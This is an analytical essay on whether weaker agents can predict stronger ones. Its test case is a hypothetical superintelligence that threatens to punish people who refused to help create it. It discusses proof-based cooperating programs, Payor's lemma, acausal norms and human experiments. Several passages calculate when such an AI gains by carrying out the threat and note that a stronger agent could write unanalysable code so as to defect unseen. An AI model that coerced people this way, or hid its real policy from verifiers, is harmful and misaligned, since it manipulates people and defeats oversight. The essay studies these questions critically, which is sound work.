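Löb's theorem implies that the system can prove the statement in quotation marks only for claims that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because anyone who trusts the system would accept the statement for every claim.

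The notation □C means "C has a proof". Löb's argument uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself and is equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof, then C".

1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can then prove that Ψ has one, because checking a proof is mechanical. It can also prove "if Ψ has a proof, then C". Together these give a proof of C, so □Ψ implies □C.
2. By assumption, □C implies C. Therefore □Ψ implies C.
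3. Step 2 is equivalent to Ψ, so the system has now proved Ψ.
4. Since Ψ has a proof, step 2 gives C.

For two DupocBots, let C be the statement "both programs cooperate". If C has a proof short enough for them to find, each program finds it and cooperates, because the proof shows that the other will cooperate. C is then true. The proof system can carry out this reasoning, so it can prove "if C has a proof, then C is true". By Löb's theorem, C therefore has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate.

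The original theorem puts no limit on the length of this proof, so it might be too long for either program to find. Critch (2016) proved a version for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a claim about the number k. Suppose the system can prove that, for all k above some value, p(k) is true if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols. If f grows faster than the logarithm of k, the system can prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. For two DupocBots, f(k) is k.

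The logarithm matters because a proof about a particular k has to include k itself, and even large numbers take few digits to write. A million takes 20 binary digits and a billion takes 30. As an invented example, suppose the general argument takes 100,000 symbols, plus 500 mentions of k. At k = 1,000,000 the whole proof takes 110,000 symbols, which is well under k, so it fits. At k = 100,000 it takes 108,500, which is more than k, so it doesn't. Duclaux and colleagues show that a threshold exists for their proof system but do not calculate it.

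Critch and colleagues describe a probabilistic version of these programs. It searches for a proof that the other program cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q itself. When two of these programs play each other, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% when q is 0.95.

Proof and simulation can also work together. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) considers pairs of different cooperative programs. Suppose DupocBot meets an ε-grounded Fair Bot. If there is a short proof that the Fair Bot is certain to cooperate, DupocBot finds it and cooperates. The Fair Bot either cooperates immediately or copies DupocBot, so it is then certain to cooperate. A short proof that the Fair Bot is certain to cooperate would therefore make this true, and Löb's theorem applies as before.

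### Payor's lemma

Löb's argument depends on the artificial sentence Ψ. A lemma by James Payor reaches a similar result without it. In Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, x stands for "everyone in the group cooperates". The formula □x → x then means that the group cooperates if there is a proof that it will, which Critch describes as the group being trustworthy. The lemma states that if the system can prove

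□(□x → x) → x,

it can prove x. In other words, if the group cooperates whenever its trustworthiness is provable, it cooperates.

The proof uses two rules. First, if the system proves a statement, it can also prove that the statement is provable. Second, if A and "A implies B" are both provable, then B is provable.

| Step | Formula | Reason | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | Logic alone | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy |
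| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | Both rules, from step 1 | If the group provably cooperates, it is provably trustworthy |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | Assumption | If the group is provably trustworthy, it cooperates |
| 4 | □x → x | Steps 2 and 3 | The group is trustworthy |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | First rule, from step 4 | The group is provably trustworthy |
| 6 | x | Steps 3 and 5 | The group cooperates |

The members of this group differ slightly from DupocBot. They act on a proof of trustworthiness, whereas DupocBot needs a proof of cooperation.

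Unlike Payor's lemma, Löb's theorem also requires the system to prove that if a statement is provable, then its provability is provable too. This difference could matter for agents that assign probabilities to statements instead of proving them. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that Löb's theorem fails in some probabilistic theories, and argues that a probabilistic form of Payor's lemma still holds.

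Nobody seems to have finished a version for limited proof lengths. A comment under *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* proposes one that distinguishes short, medium and long proofs, but its author had not yet worked out the lengths. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem is therefore the better-established result for agents with fixed computational limits.

### Large programs with short proofs

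The argument that two DupocBots cooperate does not depend on how much else either program can do. A weaker agent that relies on proof is limited by the length of the shortest proof about the stronger agent's choice, and that proof can be short even when the stronger agent's program is very large.

A stronger agent might have a trillion lines of code for tasks such as designing factories and running economies. For the present decision, its first few lines search for a proof, at most a million symbols long, that the other agent will cooperate. If they find one, the stronger agent cooperates and stops. Otherwise, it runs the rest of its code. The weaker agent is DupocBot with the same limit on proof length. If a million symbols is above the threshold, there is a proof that both cooperate. Of the stronger agent's code, this proof concerns only the first few lines, so adding another trillion lines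 at the end would not affect it.

A stronger agent might have only twenty lines of code, which try all 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible keys to an encrypted file. The agent defects if a key opens the file and cooperates if none does. If none does, the agent will cooperate, but for a well-designed cipher no known proof of this is much shorter than going through the keys. DupocBot finds no proof and defects. If some key did open the file, anyone who had that key could prove in a few lines that the agent would defect.

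Critch and colleagues point out that a program written in "spaghetti code", meaning code too tangled to analyse, may always cooperate and still get no cooperation from DupocBot. DupocBot cooperates only when it can verify that the other program will cooperate.

In the notation of the previous section, a weaker agent that trusts only sound proofs has a q of 0, because it never expects cooperation from a program that will defect. If the stronger agent will cooperate, p is 1 when a proof of this fits the budget and 0 when it doesn't. The weaker agent therefore discriminates either perfectly or not at all, depending on how the stronger agent's program is written.

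The size of the program still matters in one respect, because a proof has to identify the program it is about. In Duclaux and colleagues' system, a proof is always at least as long as the statement it proves, so if the statement quotes a trillion lines of code, a million-symbol proof will be too short. Critch's theorem therefore gives each agent an extra allowance that depends on the length of the other's source code. For the trillion-line program, a shorter proof can cover every program that starts with the same few lines, and the weaker agent can check that this one does.

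### Unequal proof budgets

Suppose the weaker agent is DupocBot with a budget of m = 10⁶ symbols and the stronger agent is DupocBot with n = 10³⁰. Critch proved that such a pair also cooperates, as long as both budgets exceed a threshold and leave room for the other program's code. The proof must fit within the smaller budget. The larger budget matters only because the proof must contain that number, and 10³⁰ takes 100 binary digits. If the stronger agent's budget were a trillion times larger, each mention of it would take about 40 more digits.

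If the weaker agent's budget is too small, say ten symbols, its search fails and it defects. The stronger agent then defects too, however much computing power it has, because no sound system can prove that the weaker agent will cooperate.

A search with a budget of a million symbols may still be impractical. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of length 100, so blind search is infeasible at lengths far below a million. But the theorem holds regardless of the order in which the programs try the strings. Critch and colleagues point out that if the programs try the proof that both cooperate first, they finish in a fraction of a second.

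This helps a weaker agent, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A stronger agent could find the proof and give it to the weaker one, but that requires contact between them, which the woman with the $10,000 does not have.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues also describe DupocBot's mirror image, CUPOD or CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two CupodBots with large budgets defect against each other, by the same reasoning as for two DupocBots, with "defect" in place of "cooperate". This happens even though CupodBot seems friendlier than DupocBot, since it cooperates by default and never defects against a cooperator.

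What DupocBot and CupodBot do when they meet was an open problem. Critch and colleagues conjectured that, with large and equal budgets, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The argument from symmetry is that mirror-image programs should take opposite actions, and DupocBot can't cooperate with a defector. But swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the two programs does not swap them inside the proof system, so a proof about one action might be longer than the matching proof about the other.

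Duclaux and colleagues settled the question for a proof system in which this cannot happen. The system represents the two actions by two constants, and an axiom states that one is 0 and the other is 1 without specifying which. Swapping the constants throughout a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs' searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate with a defector, which soundness rules out. Both searches therefore fail, and at every budget k DupocBot defects while CupodBot cooperates.

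Duclaux and colleagues also checked this and their other results in Lean 4, a programming language in which a small core program verifies every step of a proof. They say this is the first such formalization of program games with limited proof lengths. The researchers designed the definitions and theorems, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code, which took about two months and runs to about 159,000 lines. To trust the results, a reader has to trust Lean's core and a library of formal logic, and check ten definitions.

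About 96,000 of those lines prove that the proof system can verify its own proofs with a limited amount of work, which the bounded version of Löb's theorem requires. Critch and colleagues had assumed that this work grows in proportion to the length of the proof. The Lean version proves a much weaker limit, that the work grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. This is still enough because the argument only has to verify proofs that are very short compared with k.

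The formalization also corrected a mistake by Critch and colleagues about a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other program's defection. They had stated that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that, given a large enough budget, it defects against every opponent. Even specialists can misjudge what a program a few lines long will do when it reasons about its own behaviour.

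### When a choice depends on a failed search

The Lean formalization settles 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on an unsolved problem about how long a proof must be to show that a search failed.

Duclaux and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a program called AntiBot, which searches for a proof of up to k symbols that it will defect against a copy of itself. If it finds one, it cooperates. Otherwise it defects. The search can't succeed, because AntiBot would then cooperate after proving that it would defect. So AntiBot defects, but no proof of this fits within k symbols. A short proof that the search failed would also prove that AntiBot defects, so there can't be one. This is the diagonal argument again, with a proof search as the predictor, and it means that proving a search has failed can take a longer proof than any the search checked.

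A person can sometimes tell what an opponent will do when DupocBot may not be able to. One example is a program that defects if it can prove that its opponent is literally CupodBot, and otherwise cooperates. It cooperates with DupocBot, since a sound proof system can't prove that DupocBot is CupodBot. But the person is assuming that the system is sound. DupocBot has to prove within its budget that the other program's search fails, and nobody knows whether it can.

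Unequal budgets matter more in such cases. If the stronger agent's budget is exponentially larger, it can check every string the weaker agent could have examined, and so prove that the weaker agent's search failed. The weaker agent cannot prove the same about the stronger agent's search. A proof that a search of n symbols fails also shows that the system has no contradiction of roughly that length, since a system with a contradiction can prove anything. Duclaux and colleagues cite a result by the logicians Friedman and Pudlák that such a proof needs at least n^c symbols, for some constant c above zero. If n is exponentially larger than the weaker agent's budget, the proof is too long for that agent.

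For DupocBot and CupodBot, these facts imply the following outcomes when the budgets are large:

| Budgets | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Defects | Cooperates |
| CupodBot's is exponentially larger | Defects | Defects |
| DupocBot's is exponentially larger | Cooperates | Cooperates |

In the second row, the weaker agent is DupocBot. It can't prove that CupodBot's search will fail, so it defects. CupodBot can prove that DupocBot will defect, so it defects too.

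In the last row, the weaker agent is CupodBot. It can't prove that DupocBot will defect, so it cooperates. DupocBot can prove that CupodBot will cooperate, so it cooperates too. But CupodBot would also cooperate with a stronger agent that defected, if that agent's code were too complicated for CupodBot to analyse. The stronger agent's decision has no effect on CupodBot's, so the stronger agent would earn more by submitting a complicated program that defects.

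### Source code, soundness and provability

To use any of these methods, the weaker agent needs the source code that the stronger agent will actually run. If the stronger agent can swap in different code after the inspection, it can deviate without being detected, and a proof about the old code no longer applies. Even the right code may not be enough, because, as Cooper and colleagues note, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Simulation works on such programs, but only for an agent with enough computing power to run them.

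The weaker agent also needs a proof system that it has good reason to trust. If the system can prove a falsehood, DupocBot may cooperate with a defector. Critch and colleagues add that the agents must be able to reason about their own reasoning, including how much work it takes to reach a conclusion. They expect any highly general reasoner to have this ability. People have it to some degree, though they could not work through a million-symbol proof unaided.

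Finally, someone has to build the stronger agent so that a short proof about its choice exists. The stronger agent benefits from this only if the weaker agent's response depends on the proof, as DupocBot's does. The same is true of threats, since a weaker agent that complies whenever it can prove that refusal would bring punishment gives a stronger agent a reason to make its punishment provable. With q at 0 and the earlier figures of 100 gained from compliance and 10 lost by punishing, the stronger agent does better by carrying out the threat than by bluffing once the chance that the weaker agent finds the proof exceeds 1/11, or about 9%.

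If the stronger agent also insists on a proof before it cooperates, the weaker agent's cooperation has to be provable too. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the cooperation theorem as a proof of concept, because programs can be transparent to each other in a way that people cannot. Critch and colleagues suggest a looser equivalent for institutions. If two organisations would each cooperate once convinced that the other will, they could inspect each other's rules and staff, then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. The statement would have no legal force, and would work only because each side had seen enough of the other to believe it.

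Nobody has built the AI, so the woman with the $10,000 has no program to run or prove anything about. She might still be able to guess what such an AI would want.

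## Inferring the decision from the stronger agent's goals

People often know what someone will achieve without knowing how. *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of world champion Garry Kasparov playing chess against a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to foresee either man's moves. In any position, he could only name the move that looks best to him, whichever of them was playing. But he still expects Kasparov to win.

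In the other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't tell which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he is confident they will arrive. To predict this, he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the roads, and plans well enough to get him there. He doesn't need to know where the journey starts, whereas an astronomer forecasting the positions of the planets starts from where they are now and works forward step by step.

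One commenter on the essay compares the driver to a thermostat. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, anyone can predict the room's temperature, but not when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. Another commenter objects that a pinball also ends up in the hole at the bottom, though nobody can trace its path. A third replies that the odds of each bounce are enough to work out where a pinball ends up. But a novice's odds for each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to work out who wins.

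Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates the difference with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in the 1990s, and an imaginary program called RandomBlue. On every turn, a novice writes down how likely Deep Blue is to make each possible move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. The novice therefore makes the same forecast of the next move for both programs.

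Suppose the novice puts the chance of a queen sacrifice at 1% on every move. Over 40 moves, RandomBlue has about a one in three chance of giving up its queen at least once, usually for nothing. She should expect to win sooner if RandomBlue does this, but to lose sooner if Deep Blue does, because Deep Blue has probably found an advantage she missed.

The woman with the $10,000 wants to know whether the AI would punish her if she refused to help. This is like predicting a move in chess rather than who will win. The AI would most like everyone to help, so that it never has to punish anyone, but that outcome is compatible with both a real threat and a bluff. She could therefore be certain that the AI will get what it wants and still not know how it treats people who refuse.

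### Intelligence and predictability

Some writers argue that even this kind of prediction is unlikely to work on a superintelligence. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019; reprinted in Mind Matters, 2019) offers a proof by contradiction. If a person could predict every decision of a superintelligence, she could make the same decisions herself and would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person. Arbital similarly argues that anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play chess as well as it does.

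The proof rules out predicting every decision, but a particular decision may still be predictable. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a perfect player of tic-tac-toe can only draw against a person who knows the game. A program less capable than people can also surprise them if it searches options they rarely consider. Predictability therefore depends on the problem as well as the difference in intelligence.

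Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability by how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. As a rule of thumb, he takes this change to be proportional to the difference in intelligence. The rule cannot hold for a choice between two options. An observer who gives even odds that an AI will punish learns exactly one bit from finding out if it does, whether the AI is slightly more intelligent than she is or a million times more.

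Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, give a different argument:

1. No intelligent system can know for certain what it will decide before it has weighed the reasons.
2. If a fairly simple procedure could predict the system's decisions with certainty, the system could run that procedure on itself.
3. It would then know its decision before weighing the reasons, which contradicts the first step.

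They conclude that no such procedure exists. They concede that the argument does not apply to merely probable predictions, since people make these about themselves all the time. For example, a person can be fairly sure they won't have ice cream for dinner without thinking about it.

This concession matters because, in the threat model, an AI's decision can influence even a weaker agent that is usually wrong about it. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that probable predictions face a separate obstacle, a theorem from cybernetics that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. But the woman only has to guess one of the AI's choices, not control the AI.

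Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's objection to reasoning from goals is harder to answer. Someone who relies on an AI's goals must first find out what they are. If its goals are just a summary of its behaviour, as when we say rabbits want carrots because they tend to eat them, then nobody can know the goals without already knowing the behaviour. If the AI acquires its goals in training, its makers may misread them. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that learns to find the red square in a maze. When it is released into the world with red paint, it starts painting the ground, because it had learned to want red ground. They agree that writing goals directly into an AI would solve the problem, but they see no sign that anyone will build advanced AI that way.

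The weaker agent may be able to infer the decision without knowing the stronger agent's final goal. In Arbital's example, someone who finds an alien machine full of superconducting cables can guess that it moves electricity efficiently, even if she doesn't know what the electricity is for. Energy is useful for almost any purpose. Similarly, an AI with almost any goal would find resources useful and would probably achieve more if it came into existence sooner.

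### The case for a rough model

These points make a serious case that the weaker agent needs only a crude picture of the stronger one. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can say that a leading engine would sooner lose a pawn than a queen, even though nobody can predict its moves. That preference follows from the aim of the game and the way the pieces move.

A threat might be just as easy to predict. Hardly any of a superintelligence's mind would affect whether it punishes people who refused to help create it. It would benefit from existing sooner, it would exist sooner if more people worked on it, and some people would work on it for fear of punishment. A person can follow this reasoning in a minute. If nothing else affects the decision, she has modelled all the parts of the AI that matter, much as DupocBot could ignore a trillion lines of irrelevant code.

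She doesn't have to be sure of it either. The future will probably be stranger than anyone's guess, but that doesn't make all guesses equally likely. In Schelling's model, a 1% chance of punishment makes her comply if X is above 99. So the objection that a superintelligence is beyond human understanding fails, since a novice doesn't understand a chess engine either.

### What the goals leave open

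The chess example is right about what people can predict, but it supports the opposite conclusion about punishment. The novice predicts the engine's move by asking which option loses less. In the threat model, once someone has refused, the AI loses 10 by punishing her and nothing by leaving her alone, so a person using the novice's method would predict that the AI punishes nobody.

Strong chess players sometimes give up a queen because they have seen that it leads to checkmate. A novice is least likely to foresee these moves, since she would have to see the checkmate too. Carrying out a threat is also a sacrifice, so to predict it, the weaker agent has to know what the stronger agent expects to gain, which depends on how the stronger agent makes decisions.

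Suppose three AIs all want to make as many paperclips as possible:

| Decision theory | What the AI believes about people | What it does after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Anything | Leaves the person alone |
| Updateless | They expect the same thing whatever its policy is | Leaves the person alone |
| Updateless | They can usually tell whether it would punish them | Punishes |

The causal AI has no reason to punish a past choice. For the updateless AIs, the best policy depends on p and q. To predict an updateless AI, the woman would have to know what it had concluded about how well people like her could predict it.

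Commitments would create further differences between AIs with the same goal. Engineers might give a fourth AI a rule against harming people, and a fifth might have agreed with other AIs not to make threats.

Someone who knew only that an AI wanted paperclips would expect the same of all five, so her p would equal her q. She would have no discrimination even if she knew the AI's goal perfectly.

Goals are a better guide to actions that serve them directly. If an AI wanted revenge for its own sake, a person who knew this could predict that it would punish her. In Schelling's terms that would be a warning, not a threat, because the AI would punish her even if nobody had foreseen it. An AI that cared about human welfare would lose more by punishing, which raises K. Knowing an AI's goals therefore helps most when its decision doesn't depend on influencing anyone.

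### Reaching the same conclusion

A defender of the rough model can reply that the weaker agent doesn't need to predict the stronger one if both reason in the same way. Two calculators of different makes both show 56 for 7 × 8, though neither contains a model of the other. They agree because they do the same calculation, which makes this a case of logical dependence.

Between exact copies the dependence is total. A human and a superintelligence have much less in common, but perhaps they only need to share one short argument:

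1. An AI gains if people help to create it.
2. More people will help if they expect it to punish those who refuse.
3. People who work through this argument will expect punishment if it leads the AI to punish, and not otherwise.
4. The AI should therefore punish those who refuse.

If the AI decides by this argument and the woman uses it to predict the AI's decision, then p is 1 and q is 0. With the earlier figures, executing yields 100 and bluffing yields 0, however large the rest of the AI's mind is.

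Step 3 holds only for an AI that stops at step 4. A more capable AI might take a fifth step and reason that people who reached step 4 have already made up their minds and cannot tell whether it thought any further, so it can save itself the effort of punishing them. If the AI takes this step, its decision no longer depends on the four-step argument, but the woman still expects punishment because she has followed only those four steps.

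Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2014, in a statement that *Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes. He compared the threat to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a player does best if the other cooperates, believing that he will do the same, and he then defects. She needs very strong knowledge of him to rule this out. Yudkowsky thought that two AIs might know each other well enough if both badly wanted to cooperate. He saw no reason for a human to try that hard to give a blackmailer an incentive to carry out its threats, and doubted that a human could.

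The defender can reply that if the fifth step is correct, the woman made a mistake by stopping at the fourth. Had she reasoned properly, she would have reached the same conclusion as the AI, and the dependence would return.

But the fifth step is correct only if she cannot follow it. If she could, the AI would know she would foresee the bluff and refuse, so it would have a reason not to bluff. A copy of the AI could always follow its reasoning, but a human would have to keep up with every consideration that might change the AI's mind, including some no human has thought of.

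Sharing part of the reasoning is not enough, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that one AI in ten stops at the short argument, and that the others go on to considerations that no human can follow. For simplicity, assume that the short argument and the further considerations are each equally likely to favour punishing or sparing people. Across all the AIs, p is then 0.55 and q is 0.45. Executing appears to yield 50.5 and bluffing 45.

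These averages are misleading in the same way as the ones about films and vengeful machines. An AI that has gone beyond the short argument knows that it has, and half of all people expect it to punish them whatever it now decides, so executing yields 45 and bluffing yields 50. The discrimination comes entirely from the AIs that stopped at the short argument. An AI would gain by stopping there only if people could see that it had stopped, and they can't detect whether it thought a little longer.

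An AI could also run a model of the woman to find out what she would conclude, without being bound by her reasoning. The predictor in Newcomb's problem models the player in the same way. Its guess depends on the player's choice, but nothing forces it to take one box itself. For the AI's decision to affect the woman, her conclusion has to depend on how the AI decides, and the AI having a good model of her doesn't ensure that.

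A person's reasoning and the AI's could certainly share arithmetic, and probably the observation that punishment uses up resources. It is less clear that they could share the short argument, because people who have read it disagree about it. Most of those who commented on Roko's post rejected it, and others have found it frightening. They all read the same few paragraphs, so something other than the argument led them to different conclusions. The AI's conclusion could therefore determine the conclusions of at most one of the two groups.

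There are also short arguments against punishment. "The choice is already in the past, so punishing it is a waste" and "a bluff would frighten them just as much" are both even shorter than the case for it. An argument may be simple enough for a human to follow, but this does not show that the AI will reason no further.

### Similarity in a single decision

The players in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* can cooperate even when they are only partly similar. Their policies take a single number as input, which measures only how differently the two players make the present decision. Two minds could differ in almost every other way and still get a low score, and the argument that a rough model is enough depends on this.

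Noise in the score does not by itself prevent cooperation. Oesterheld and colleagues consider noise spread evenly between zero and some maximum. They prove that if the other player's cooperation is worth at least twice what a player gains by defecting, it is an equilibrium for both players to set their thresholds for cooperating to that maximum, however large it is.

In their proof, any difference between the two thresholds shows up in full, but a stronger agent might be able to hide part of it. With the earlier payoffs, a player who lowered her threshold from 1 to 0.8 saw her average payoff fall from 3 to 2.8. Suppose only a quarter of the difference reaches the score, so that the score rises by 0.05 instead of 0.2. The other player then cooperates 95% of the time and she cooperates 75% of the time. Her payoff is 3 × 0.95 + 0.25 = 3.1, so exploiting the other player is now worthwhile. With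 these payoffs, cooperation survives if more than half of the difference is visible and fails if less than half is visible, however similar the two policies were to begin with.

Oesterheld and colleagues also show that in symmetric games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, under certain conditions on the score, an equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if no other equilibrium is better for both. A player who was getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy. The result doesn't extend to a human facing a superintelligence, because the human cannot copy the superintelligence's policy. A threat is also not a symmetric game, since only one side can punish.

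They also warn that, in many settings, their method of training networks to cooperate may not prepare a network for an opponent that has trained to win. The method teaches each network to tell copies of itself from randomly generated opponents, so the network may cooperate with policies that are not similar enough to its own. People likewise have more practice at recognising minds like their own than at detecting a capable agent that has a reason to appear similar.

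Someone or something also has to supply the score. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a trusted mediator could do this, or that both agents might be able to see that their policies came from the same code base. They conjecture that knowing similar learning procedures produced both policies could be enough. The woman with the $10,000 has only her own impression of how much an AI would think like her, and she would have the same impression even if the AI thought quite differently.

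### What a whole population would accept

In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), Critch argues that if many civilisations can reason about each other without contact, working out what they would broadly agree on is more efficient than bargaining with them one at a time. He therefore considers it a mistake to concentrate on one distant agent. He expects the civilisations to work this out with arguments, because simulating each other would take far more computation.

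The reasoning looks circular because an agent is asking what agents who ask this question would support. Critch thinks the reasoning can settle in a few steps, as in Payor's lemma. He regards moral philosophy as humanity's rough attempt at this kind of reasoning.

Critch's main candidate for a widely shared norm is respect for boundaries, which means getting consent before crossing them. Boundaries include cell membranes, skin, garden fences, computer firewalls and national borders. Applied to beliefs, the norm would be that someone who opens her mind to another agent should receive true and helpful ideas. He also expects the norms to give civilisations time to discover them, because almost everyone would prefer that.

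If he is right, this could help the weaker agent a great deal. A tourist doesn't need to judge a shopkeeper's character to expect that he won't rob her. She only needs to know that robbery is illegal and that the police can catch him. Similarly, a human who cannot read a superintelligence might rely on other superintelligences that can. She would need to understand the norm, but not any particular AI's mind.

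However, the comparison holds only if the norm protects her. One reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* agrees with Critch that abstract reasoning and whole populations matter more than simulation and single trades, but doubts that the norm would protect humans. People are usually nice so that others will be nice to them, and an agent with little to fear has less reason to be nice. Humans might not be advanced enough to belong to the group, or their treatment of animals might already have marked them as defectors.

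A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* compares humans to explorers entering a jungle, whose inhabitants may have norms among themselves that don't benefit newcomers. Another commenter suggests that the norms cover everyone who honestly tries to find and follow them. That would include humans who tried and exclude anyone who exploited them.

The content of the norms is also uncertain. The same reviewer notes that human morality reflects human biases and life on Earth, and that most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals for some reason unknown to us. There would then be a norm against them that no human philosopher had considered. The reviewer finds the idea about boundaries plausible but says that Critch has produced few convincing mathematical models of it.

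Critch does not expect the norms to make AI safe. He strongly suspects AI systems would not automatically discover and obey them, just as humans often treat each other badly despite knowing better.

Reasoning of this kind can give the woman with the $10,000 at most a base rate. Suppose she concludes from it that one superintelligence in a thousand would carry out such a threat, when she had previously thought it was one in twenty. In Schelling's model she would now comply only if X were above 999, instead of 19, so she would refuse many demands she would once have met. But she would assign the same one-in-a-thousand chance to an AI that follows the norms and to the rare one that breaks them. Her p would still equal her q, so neither AI could gain anything from her by carrying out its threat.

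## Experiments on predicting more capable players

In experiments where less capable players predict or respond to more capable ones, a weaker player may change her behaviour because someone has told her that the opponent is strong, or because she can tell what this particular opponent would do. Only the second is discrimination, the gap between p and q.

An invented experiment shows how to separate the two. A computer opponent threatens each participant. The researchers tell half the participants that it is a brilliant strategist and the other half that it is a poor one. Whatever they say, half of the opponents would really punish a refusal and half would not. Suppose these shares of participants comply:

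| | Opponent would punish | Opponent would bluff |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant hears it is strong** | 70% | 60% |
| **Participant hears it is weak** | 40% | 30% |

The description raises compliance by 30 percentage points, and the opponent's policy raises it by 10. If compliance earns the opponent 100 and punishing loses it 10, an opponent with a strong reputation gets an average of 67 by executing its threats and 60 by bluffing. If compliance in the top row were 70% under both policies, executing would still yield 67, but bluffing would yield 70. The reputation would then make the opponent money but give it no reason to punish.

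To measure discrimination, an experiment must vary the opponent's behaviour as well as the description, and it must vary the two independently to show which one mattered.

### Opponents with a strong reputation

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a guessing game. Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3. If the others guess at random, their average is about 50, so a good guess is near 30. If the others also work this out, a good guess is lower still, and repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the Nash equilibrium.

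Each student played against other students first and later against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, described in the instructions as "advanced language models". The average guess was 29 against students and 23 against the models. The share of students who guessed 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3% (eleven people). Six of the eleven explained that the models would reason their way to 0, and four expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone would share the prize.

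In fact both models, which are far weaker than current ones, chose 50. Any lower guess beats two guesses of 50. A guess of 0 makes the target 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50, and a guess of 49 makes it 33.1, which is closer to 49. The students' mistake about the models therefore did not hurt their results.

The students learned what the models had chosen only at the end of the experiment, so they would have made the same guesses if the models had chosen 0. The change in their behaviour was therefore entirely an effect of the description. The twelve students who had passed three tests of strategic reasoning made up a sixth of the sample but more than a third of those who guessed 0 against the models. They could work out that 0 was the equilibrium, but this did not help them notice that the models would not choose it.

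Even the effect of the description is uncertain. The games against students always came first, so practice may explain part of the difference. In one of the four sessions, the human version of this game was the first task. Without that session, the difference in average guesses falls from 6 to 4.1 and is no longer statistically significant. Guesses of 0 are still more common against the models (16.7%) than against students (5.6%), but this could also be chance (p = 0.066). Barak and Costa-Gomes cite an earlier experiment in which people similarly guessed lower against graduate students than against undergraduates.

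A second group of experiments uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue. Suppose a pot starts at $5 and doubles whenever a player continues, and whoever stops takes four-fifths of it. The first player can stop immediately and take $4. If she continues and the second player stops, she gets $2 of the $10. On the last turn, stopping pays more than continuing, so the other player should stop one turn earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, so the first player should stop immediately. Economists call this reasoning backward induction. In most experiments, people instead let the pot grow for a while.

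Chess players may play the centipede game differently. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, found that 69% of highly ranked chess players stopped immediately, as did every grandmaster. Futility Closet's *The Centipede Game* (2013) reports that only 3% of games between students ended in the first round. When Palacios-Huerta and Volij matched students with chess players in a laboratory, immediate stopping, which backward induction predicts, was ten times as common as in games between students. Chess players continued more often against students than against each other.

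These students faced opponents who had a reputation for thinking ahead and who actually stopped sooner. The reputation and the behaviour changed together, so either could explain the result.

The two can call for different choices. With the payoffs above, the first player can stop and take $4. If she continues, she gets $2 if her opponent stops and can otherwise take $16 on her next turn, so continuing pays more on average unless the opponent stops more than about 86% of the time. If chess players stopped 69% of the time on the second turn, continuing would be worth about $6.34 on average. A student who knew how often each group stopped would therefore continue against an ordinary chess player and stop against a grandmaster, while one who knew only that chess players are good at backward induction would stop against both.

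Another study, *Checkmate*, casts doubt on the reputation itself. World-class chess players behaved like students in the centipede game and almost never stopped immediately. Yet many of them reasoned backwards correctly in Race to 100, a game in which players take turns adding to a running total and whoever reaches 100 wins. It would have been wrong to predict from this ability that they would stop immediately in the centipede game, where continuing might make both players richer.

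### Teaching grandmasters a chess program's moves

The gap in ability is much larger between people and AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and plays at a superhuman level. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether grandmasters could learn to find AlphaZero's moves.

The researchers first searched AlphaZero's neural network for patterns of activity that distinguished the plans it chose from the ones it rejected. They kept the patterns, or "concepts", that a weaker program could learn from examples and that seemed to be missing from human games. For each concept, they collected chess positions in which AlphaZero's choice relied on it.

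Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to find the best move in a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and tried again on new positions that used the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
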